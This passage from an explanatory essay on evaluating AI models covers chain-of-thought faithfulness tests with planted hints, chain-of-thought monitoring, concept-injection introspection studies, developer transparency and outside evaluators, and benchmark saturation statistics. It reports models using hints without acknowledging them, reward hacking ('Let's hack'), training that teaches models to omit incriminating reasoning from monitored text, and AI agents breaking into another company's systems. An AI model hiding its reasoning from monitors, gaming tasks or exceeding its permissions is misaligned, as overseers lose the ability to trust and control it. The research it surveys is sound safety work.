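$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{answers changed by the hint, with the hint acknowledged}}{\text{answers changed by the hint}}$$

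Young reports that Chen and colleagues measured how often models mentioned a hint in their written reasoning when it had swayed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful chains of thought, which left the hint out, also tended to be longer than faithful ones. In a further experiment, reinforcement learning (training by reward) made models rely on hints more often, but they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

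Young used 498 questions on academic subjects and six kinds of hint. One kind only reordered the options and rarely changed the answer. The other five changed it in 10,276 cases, about a third of the runs that included them. Young scored these cases in two ways. In one, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a pipeline accepted any chain of thought containing certain keywords, such as "professor", and sent the rest to a panel of three models.

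| Model (developer) | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (DeepSeek) | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think (AI2) | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| Step-3.5-Flash (StepFun) | 75.3% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 (MiniMax) | 73.1% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B (Qwen) | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B (Baidu) | 62.8% | 75.1% |
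| Nemotron-Nano-9B (NVIDIA) | 60.9% | 67.4% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think (AI2) | 56.9% | 80.2% |
| QwQ-32B (Qwen) | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash (ByteDance) | 39.7% | 37.1% |

Size explains little of the spread, since QwQ and the larger OLMo both have 32 billion weights but are 25 points apart. In the DeepSeek and Qwen families, the newer model did better than the older one, which is encouraging, but two pairs are too few to show a trend. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) had already found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than models without that training.

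How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. According to the Sonnet judge, they acknowledged it 79% of the time when it supposedly came from unauthorised access to the answer key, 54% when it came from the professor, and 36% when it was a claim that the model had chosen the same option before. All of Young's hints were wrong, which may have raised these rates. In a study of logic puzzles that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 95% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

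No single figure here should be given much weight. On the professor hint, the pipeline counted 97% of cases as faithful and the Sonnet judge 54%. Most of that gap probably comes from different standards for what counts as acknowledging a hint, because a model can mention the professor, argue at length from other premises, and still reach the professor's answer. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in the original experiment and 75% in Young's. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser criterion and changes to the model since the first test may explain the difference. Some answers must also have changed by chance, and in those cases the hint had no effect for the model to acknowledge.

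The final answer shown to the user is usually even less informative than the chain of thought. Using a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought referred to the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as models suppressing the acknowledgement. But the prompt required them to select exactly one option, so a model following instructions would also be likely to give a short answer without explaining how it got there. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer often won't learn about the hint.

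A more basic objection is that an explanation can leave something out without being unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a transformer does many things in parallel, so any account of its computation in sentences has to compress and select. This seems right, and the test does not measure how much of the computation is missing. But the objection is weaker in this case, because the hint changed the answer, and a summary that omits the deciding factor is a poor one for most purposes. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also reports unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts, without planted hints.

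### When a model has to write its reasoning down

Following a professor's hint takes almost no work, so a model can do it without writing anything about it. Harder tasks can require the model to write out its reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for reading chains of thought on this difference. Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations wrote the paper jointly.

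The argument starts from how a transformer computes. While it produces one token, information passes up through the layers and never back down. Later positions in the text can use what earlier positions computed, but only in the same layer or a higher one. If a calculation has more consecutive steps than the model has layers, some result from near the top has to get back to the bottom, which can only happen if the model writes a token and reads it in again. The chain of thought therefore serves as working memory, much as paper does for a person doing long division. For a hard enough problem, some of the reasoning that produces the answer must pass through the text.

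Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud, and distinguish it from a propensity to do so. A model may write down reasoning that it didn't need to write down, and monitors have caught misbehaviour by reading it, including models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task. But that propensity can change. Necessity is a firmer basis for monitoring, although it guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears. Even on a hard task, the text could look harmless while leaving out the part that matters. It could also use words in a way people can't decode, though Korbak and colleagues don't expect that by default, because models learn from human language and tend to use it as people do. They also leave open whether the most serious harms would require difficult reasoning.

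In earlier studies, researchers cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them to see whether the answer changed. According to Young's summary, the effect varied a great deal from task to task, as one would expect if models rely on the written reasoning for some tasks and make little use of it for others.

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI systems, describes a version of the hint experiment with clues that range from trivial to hard. The maths problems had whole-number answers, which made lucky guesses unlikely, and the models had failed each one ten times out of ten without help. A correct answer therefore meant that the model had used the clue. METR measured a clue's difficulty by how often a model could work it out without writing anything. The professor's hint was trivial by this measure,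 but a clue that required several steps of arithmetic might not be.

METR also separated two standards of faithfulness. The strict standard requires a model to acknowledge the clue, while the relaxed one requires only that it show every major step. If a clue gives the answer as 7 + 8 × 2, a model that writes "8 × 2 is 16, plus 7 is 23" without mentioning a clue meets only the relaxed standard. Models did not reliably meet the strict standard even on hard clues, but they almost always met the relaxed one when they needed to write out their reasoning to use the clue. Out of 21,272 such runs, METR found three that were plausibly unfaithful by the relaxed standard, and even those may have been labelling errors.

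The researchers then gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem and the chain of thought, but not the clue, and had it judge whether the first model had used one. It detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue, and did almost as well when the clue was trivial, but it also wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs that used no clue. The rarer the behaviour, the larger the share of alarms that are false. If 10 runs in 1,000 used a clue, the detector would flag all or nearly all of them, along with about 38 of the others, so roughly four alarms in five would be false. That is acceptable if an alarm only prompts a closer look, but less so if it gets the user blocked.

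These results are good evidence that an incomplete chain of thought can still be very informative. But they come from only three models, and the researchers used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them. Following a clue to a maths problem is also only a stand-in for the behaviour people worry about. Most importantly, the results give the lawyer little reason to feel reassured, because the remark about enforceability was as easy to follow as the professor's hint.

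### How training can make the text less informative

Developers of reasoning models usually reward the final answer and don't score the chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues see this as the source of the chain of thought's value, because training then has no direct tendency to remove from it anything that looks bad.

Rewarding good-looking reasoning can make a chain of thought a less reliable guide to how the model reached its answer. Imagine two runs in which a model follows the professor's hint. One chain of thought mentions the hint, and the other gives a tidy argument from first principles. If the grader (a person or program that scores outputs during training) scores tidy arguments higher, it will reward the second, and training will make such text more likely. The model still follows the hint, but a reader can no longer tell from the chain of thought. The same could happen with more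 serious misbehaviour. OpenAI has a policy against grading chains of thought directly because, as its *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* explains, a model rewarded for well-behaved reasoning may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts while it continues to misbehave.

OpenAI discovered that the policy had failed in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, where graders had seen chains of thought. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside assessment by Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Anthropic has had similar accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* cites the company's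 disclosure that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function for its Mythos model and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Even a developer that avoids such mistakes can affect the chain of thought indirectly. The same weights produce the chain of thought and the final answer, so rewarding polished answers may also polish the reasoning. A penalty on length may cut out important steps. Scaling up reinforcement learning might make the text drift away from readable English, and new designs that reason in activations instead of words would leave much less to read. Korbak and colleagues don't rule out supervising the chain of thought, since the improvement in behaviour might outweigh the loss of visibility. They also decline to recommend showing it to users, because publicity could create pressure to make it look safe.

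If monitorability can decline, developers need to track it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model grade chains of thought for legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). This is easy to run, but a chain of thought could score well on both even if the model reached its answer another way. In September, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

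### Can models report their own internal states?

A model might also use some internal access to its own computation to answer questions about it, as people seem to do when they say what they are thinking about. Conversation alone can't establish this, because an invented report may read just like a real one. Lindsey therefore put something into a model's activations and checked whether the model reported it.

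To get a vector for a concept such as dust, he recorded the activations $h$ at one layer for the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for the same prompt with other words:

$$v_{\text{dust}} = h_{\text{dust}} - \bar{h}_{\text{other words}}$$

He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, asked whether it detected one, and added a multiple of $v_{\text{dust}}$ to its activations while it responded. A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, reported an injected thought, and named the right concept. The model also had to report the injection before it wrote the word "dust". Otherwise, the injection might have pushed it to write the word, and it could have inferred the injection from its own output.

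Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best of the models Lindsey tested, succeeding on about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and strength. In 100 trials with no injection, the released Claude models never falsely claimed to detect one. Injecting the same vectors during unrelated yes-or-no questions didn't produce more "yes" answers, so a general bias towards "yes" can't explain the result. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything after an injection of "ocean", then remarked that the ocean remained calm. Success depended on telling the model about the setup. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 answers out of 50 suggested awareness of the injected concept.

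Later work on open-weight models shows that how often a model reports an injected concept can depend heavily on the prompt. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek et al., 2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. By default, the model reported 0.3% of the injections. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the rate rose to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. The model's activations carried a clear signal of the injection even when it answered that there was none, though the signal weakened in the last layers. A low success rate may therefore reflect a tendency not to report injections as much as an inability to detect them.

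Noticing an injection and identifying it may also be different abilities. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) measures them separately in Google's Gemma3-27B, using 500 concepts. At the setting that worked best overall, the model detected 242 of the concepts at least 32% of the time and the other 258 less often. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) examines models' wrong guesses about injected concepts and argues that detection doesn't depend on the concept's content. It finds the results highly sensitive to the prompt, but some evidence of introspection survives its controls. Lindsey saw something similar with random vectors. Opus 4.1 occasionally noticed them, then described them with words that followed no pattern.

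The Qwen result suggests that some content does reach the model's report. With nine possible concepts, a perfect report would carry log₂ 9, or about 3.2, bits of information. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured 0.61 bits without the extra document and 1.05 bits with it, about a third of the maximum.

Even a successful report includes details that no one has verified. Opus 4.1 described one injected concept as "overly intense", and Lindsey could confirm that it had detected the injection and named the concept, but not that the description matched anything inside the model. The lawyer wants to know which of the many things in a long prompt swayed the answer, which is harder to establish. She can learn more about the effect of her own remark by deleting it and asking the question again several times, because answers vary even when the prompt stays the same.

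## What do developers disclose, and what can outsiders check?

The lawyer's experiment works only if the same model answers her question with and without the remark, and she can't be sure of that with a closed model. The company may update the weights or change the system prompt (instructions it adds to every conversation) between her two attempts. It may also switch to a quantized version, which stores the weights less precisely to save money and can give different answers. She could detect a large change by rerunning 200 questions with known answers every week. But a fall from 95% to 92% correct could easily be chance, and even after a clear fall she wouldn't know what the company had changed.

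Secrecy is the second sense of "black box". Companies withhold most of their training data, so outsiders can't find out whether a model has already seen a test's questions. They also choose which internal test results to publish, so outsiders can't tell how typical the published ones are.

### Four levels of access

What an outsider can check depends on the kind of access the developer allows.

| Access | What the outsider gets | Questions it can answer | What stays hidden |
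|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Answers to prompts | How often is the model right on my own cases? | Updates, training data, internal tests |
| Deeper query access | Unreleased models, raw chains of thought, versions without safeguards | What would the model do with its filters off? Does its reasoning reveal misbehaviour? | Internal computation, company procedures |
| Open weights | A permanent copy to run, inspect and modify | Does a result repeat on an identical model? What happens if I change an activation? | Training data, internal tests |
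| Staff and records | Interviews, logs, training data, internal results | Were the test questions in the training data? Which results did the company leave out? | Whatever the company puts off limits |

METR had deeper query access in early 2026, for a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, which companies often hide from customers. METR has also seen some records. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses part of an Anthropic risk report, METR used five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

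Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a developer's own monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by prompting a model.

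When a model has open weights, anyone can inspect them and keep a copy that the developer can't silently update. The model is still hard to understand, because its activations are unlabelled numbers. Releasing the weights also doesn't disclose what the developer trained the model on.

### The transparency index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of an annual assessment, is the most systematic measure of what companies disclose. It gives a company one point for each of 100 indicators on which the company discloses enough, even if the practice disclosed is a bad one. Of these indicators, 34 cover the resources used to build the company's main model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution and use. One indicator covers whether the company discloses its five largest sources of licensed training data, and another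 covers whether it discloses the quantization of the model it serves to customers.

The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. The average score was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba scored in between, averaging 36.

The fall in the average score from 58 to 41 exaggerates the decline. The researchers changed the indicators and made several of them harder to satisfy. They also added four companies with low scores (xAI, Midjourney, DeepSeek and Alibaba). Without those four, the average would have been about 49. Still, seven of the nine companies assessed in both years scored lower. Meta lost 29 points and Mistral lost 37. Some companies also stopped disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training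 compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

Companies disclose least about training data, training compute, how people use their models, and how that use affects the economy. According to the website of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee much openness, since DeepSeek and Alibaba both release weights but scored 32 and 26.

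The most important disclosure gap for readers of benchmark scores is train-test overlap, the share of a test that also appears in the training data. Wan and colleagues found that no company discloses it adequately, so outsiders can't check a basic condition for trusting a published score. Companies publish many test results, but often without the code and prompts needed to reproduce them.

The index partly measures how much effort companies put into reporting. Companies that wrote their own transparency reports scored considerably higher, but only 7 of the 23 that the researchers contacted did so. A low score may mean that a company didn't bother to collect the information, though customers who need it still don't have it. Even when a company scores high, its disclosures may not have been verified by anyone.

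### What a missing score means

Companies can also mislead readers with accurate scores by choosing which ones to publish. Suppose two equally good models would each average 95% over many questions, and their developers run them on ten benchmarks with 200 questions each. If their errors are independent, each model will lead on four or five benchmarks by luck. A developer that publishes only those results will appear to have the better model, by nearly two points on average. Some developers do something similar with public leaderboards, by testing several private versions of a model and publishing the best score.

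Readers can't easily correct for this, because a score can be missing for several reasons and the public record usually doesn't show which. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) compared published scores for Indian models with those for leading models from elsewhere. Where a score was missing, the developer might never have run the test, might have run it and kept the result private, or might have left it out because of its cost or because it was saturated.

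Saturation probably explains some of the gaps. The Indian model Sarvam-105B scores 90.6 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 98.6 on MATH-500, a test of mathematics. The leading models in the comparison have no published score on either test, but this doesn't suggest that they are bad at mathematics. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, Sarvam-105B scores 11.2 and Claude Opus 5 scores 64.7, both using tools. Someone who saw only Sarvam-105B's first two scores would greatly overestimate how close it is to the leading models.

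Other gaps are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 5 has the highest score in the comparison on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, with 79.2% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 73.0%. But Agarwal and Jain found no published Anthropic score on three other coding benchmarks, and GPT-5.6 Sol leads on all three. Opus 5 might have scored higher on them or much lower. India's government faces the same uncertainty about the models it funds. Of the 12 organisations it selected for support in building models, only one publishes results in several areas of ability. That doesn't show that the other 11 have weak models, but it gives the government little public evidence of what it is paying for.

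An outside body that ran the same tests on every model and published every result would solve most of this. It could run the tests through a public interface, without seeing any secrets, but it would need the developers' help to rule out overlap between the training data and the test data.

### Reasons for secrecy

One reason developers withhold information is that it could be misused. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to the company's safety work could help malicious actors, so Anthropic lets outside evaluators examine it in private and has them share evidence and conclusions about the risks. Readers then have to trust the evaluator about whatever stays private, but that is better than having only the developer's word.

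Trade secrets are harder to handle. Companies fear that evaluators will take proprietary information to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The safeguards under discussion include having company employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. But a fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. For example, how a company rewards its model in training would interest competitors, and it also affects whether the model learns to leave incriminating reasoning out of its chain of thought.

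Evaluators respond by asking for the right to tell readers what a company removed and whether it mattered. The METR risk report states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. This seems a reasonable compromise as long as the evaluator can also publish a statement that important information was redacted.

Companies also worry that someone with access to the weights might steal them. Evaluators can reduce this risk by working on the company's premises and machines. Developers also have a good reason to keep test questions private, since publishing them lets them leak into the training data of later models. But this doesn't justify withholding train-test overlap, because a developer could publish the overlap as a percentage without revealing any questions.

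### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and to have a policy for complying with copyright law. These duties began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Developers must also document how they trained and tested a model, and give this documentation to regulators on request. Developers of the most powerful models must assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers of less powerful open models are exempt from some of the documentation duties.

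The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But most of the detailed information goes to regulators. A law firm reading a public summary of data sources won't learn whether they included a contract-law benchmark.

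In the United States, the main duties come from state law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. The report must summarize their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. They may redact trade secrets but must describe and justify the redactions. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the state attorney general's allegation that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

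Leading AI executives also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in late September. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but the accord is voluntary, and Reuters notes that the one-page text doesn't specify how evaluators should conduct reviews.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to employees'. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would allow this too. Amodei wanted the evaluators to be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as October 5 both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all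 of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

By mid-October, Anthropic had given six METR employees company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR can dispute a redaction publicly without revealing what it covers. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

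On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in its alignment tests. Goodfire will use interpretability tools to analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts.

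These arrangements are narrower than Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme doesn't meet the September commitment.

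Under its terms with Apollo, OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers would know that information was missing but not what it was.

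Evaluators also have a reason to be gentle with developers, because developers choose whom to let in. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Reuters reports that they stood by their findings. They had changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI, but said it had lost nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admitted that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators had influenced how they wrote, edited and redacted the report. A legal right to evaluate models without an invitation, which the European Commission already has, would weaken that incentive.

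## Why do benchmarks stop telling the best models apart?

Many well-known tests no longer show which of the leading models is better. In ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list from the nonprofit that organises the test, puts Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 96.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5%. Both models are so close to the maximum score that the test can show little difference between them. They are 14 points apart on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of the same kind of puzzle. On ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small games without instructions, Inkling 2 Small scores 2.55% and GPT-6.2 scores 100%. The scaffold can make a big difference on ARC-AGI-3, so the gap between the models themselves may be somewhat smaller.

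### Saturation and stagnation

Researchers have complained about saturated benchmarks for years without agreeing on what "saturated" means. Some mean that models have matched people, and others that models have hit a fixed ceiling. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score that seems achievable. If the scores are close together but well below that maximum, the benchmark has only stagnated. The definition leaves out matching people because human scores are often missing or inconsistent, and because two models can both beat people and still differ from each other.

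Something like stagnation happened on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level academic questions. On an earlier version of the leaderboard in Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)*, the top three models scored 37.7%, 36.5% and 36.2%, each give or take about two points. Scale AI ranks a model by counting how many others are significantly better, so all three ranked first. (Its rule is strict enough that two models 3.5 points apart would count as tied, although a standard test of the difference would separate them.) The three models were about equally good at the test, but it left plenty of room for higher scores. Each got more than 60% of the questions wrong, and Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of models, has since measured 55.5% for Claude Fable 5 on the text-only questions.

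Akhtar and Reuel's slides on *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) give ARC-AGI-1 as another example, in which models' scores clustered below the ceiling until a breakthrough in design let them rise again. A saturated test needs replacing, while a stagnated one may separate models again when better models come out. But it is often hard to tell which has happened, because nobody knows a benchmark's true ceiling in advance. The ceiling may be below 100%, for instance if the answer key contains errors.

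### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues turned their definition into a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the gap between the best model's score, $s_1$, and the fifth-best model's score, $s_5$. They chose five because most of the leaderboards they used list only five to seven recent, capable models.

They begin with the standard error of each score, which measures how much it would vary by chance with a different sample of questions:

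$$\mathrm{SE}(s) = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = n^{\alpha}$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions. If $\alpha$ is 1, this is the ordinary standard error. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.5 instead, which replaces $n$ with its square root, so a test with 2,500 questions counts as if it had 50. They then divide the gap between the two models by the standard error of that gap:

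$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}(s_1)^2 + \mathrm{SE}(s_5)^2}}$$

Finally, they convert $R$ into the index:

$$S = e^{-R^2}$$

If the top five models all have the same score, $R$ is 0 and $S$ is 1. As the gap between their scores grows, $S$ falls towards 0. The researchers sort benchmarks into five levels of saturation: very low ($S$ below 0.01), low (up to 0.3), moderate (up to 0.7), high (up to 0.9) and very high (above 0.9).

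Suppose that the best model scores 90% on 2,500 questions and the fifth-best scores 88%. The result depends almost entirely on $\alpha$:

| | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of questions | 50 | 2,500 |
| Standard error of the gap | 6.3 points | 0.9 points |
| R | 0.32 | 2.26 |
| S | 0.90 | 0.006 |
| Saturation | very high | very low |

The researchers say they set $\alpha$ to 0.5 because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With $\alpha$ at 1, the largest benchmarks would have such small standard errors that they would hardly ever count as saturated. I don't think size alone is a good reason to discount the largest benchmarks, because a longer test can detect smaller differences.

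A better reason for some discount is that questions about the same passage, or built from the same template, aren't independent. More questions also can't remove errors caused by a badly worded prompt. But the data don't show that the square root is the right discount. Models also answer the same questions and tend to fail on the same ones, however, so comparing them question by question can detect smaller gaps than this formula, which treats the two scores as independent.

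### Are half of all benchmarks saturated?

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks, most of which AI companies use in their own reports. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of them, including 14 in the top bin. People now often quote the result as "nearly half".

The researchers also tested how much their settings mattered. When they raised $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 1, the order of the benchmarks from most to least saturated changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same bin. The researchers point out that most of the others moved to a neighbouring bin. With the stable order, that is a fair defence of the ranking, but the figure of 29 depends on which bin each benchmark falls into.

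Raising $\alpha$ can only lower $S$, so the 49 benchmarks that changed bins all moved to less saturated ones. At most 25 of the 60 could still have counted as saturated: the 14 from the top bin, plus 11 of the 15 from the bin below. The true number is probably much lower. Setting $\alpha$ to 0, which treats every test as a single question, has the opposite effect. Only 14 benchmarks stayed in the same bin. These must be the 14 already at the top, so the other 46 all moved up.

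The paper works through five benchmarks in detail. The last column below uses the same figures with $\alpha$ set to 1.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | S at α = 0.5 | S at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | 0.0002 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.0001 |
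| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.0001 |

The bins don't apply to the last column. With $\alpha$ at 1, five equally good models would typically give an $S$ of around 0.07, because luck alone would spread their scores. MATH-500 and LiveBench are above that, so they can't separate the top five by ordinary statistics either. LiveCodeBench is far below it, so the 3.9-point gap between its leaders is probably real. The default setting hides that gap by treating 1,000 questions as about 32.

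The top models on LiveBench score only about 79%, which the researchers describe as stagnation. The index can't distinguish stagnation from saturation because it uses the best score so far as its estimate of the ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling. Of the three benchmarks in the table that count towards a total like 29, only MATH-500 clearly fits the definition of saturation. LiveBench has stagnated, and the third probably still separates the leading models.

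The study does support the weaker claim that the leading models of 2025 scored close together on many popular text benchmarks. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) read it similarly in *EvalSafetyGap*. They stress that saturation depends on which models are compared and how, and that it doesn't prove a benchmark invalid, although it does make small score differences weak evidence of differences in ability. They also cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, readers would have had trouble telling whether a one-point lead meant anything.

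Whether ARC-AGI-1 can tell models apart depends on which models are compared. Five models tested since October 2026 have tied at 98.5%, which gives an $S$ of 1 whatever the value of $\alpha$. But other models that ARC Prize tested in the same period scored from 22.7% to 96.5%, so the test could still help a company choose among cheaper or open models.

### What makes a benchmark last?

Akhtar and colleagues also recorded 14 properties of each benchmark to find out which ones are associated with saturation. Age and size had the most consistent effects in a regression that considered many properties together. The regression accounts for 88% of the variation in the index, but such a close fit isn't very impressive with so many properties and only 60 benchmarks.

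In the study, 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Older benchmarks could plausibly be more saturated because developers have had longer to tune their models to them and the questions have had longer to leak into training data. The study can't show whether either of these is the cause. The 42.9% is perhaps more surprising, since it means that many benchmarks become saturated before they are two years old.

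Larger tests had lower saturation, but this is partly a result of the formula. For a given gap, more questions mean a smaller standard error, a larger $R$ and a lower $S$. The advice to use more questions to detect small differences is sound, but it doesn't depend on the study's findings.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. The researchers name ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, as examples that had resisted saturation despite long exposure. They acknowledge that age may explain part of the difference, because the crowdsourced benchmarks in their sample were older. Expert design may have delayed saturation on the ARC-AGI tests, but it didn't prevent it. ARC-AGI-1 now has the five-way tie at 98.5%, and the best score on ARC-AGI-2 is 95.8%.

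The study's most quoted finding is that private test sets, whose questions developers can't see, don't slow saturation. Akhtar and Reuel's slides list it under "myth busting". The study gives no evidence that privacy slows saturation, but only 4 of its 60 benchmarks were private, so it could easily have missed a large effect. If privacy halved the chance of saturation, from 48% to 24%, two or more of the four would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, and private tests would look no better than public ones.

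Several other properties made no clear difference. Benchmarks with open-ended questions were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones, with about 30 benchmarks of each kind. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks that researchers cited more often were more saturated, but the link was no longer significant once the study took age into account.

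### Questions that every model gets right

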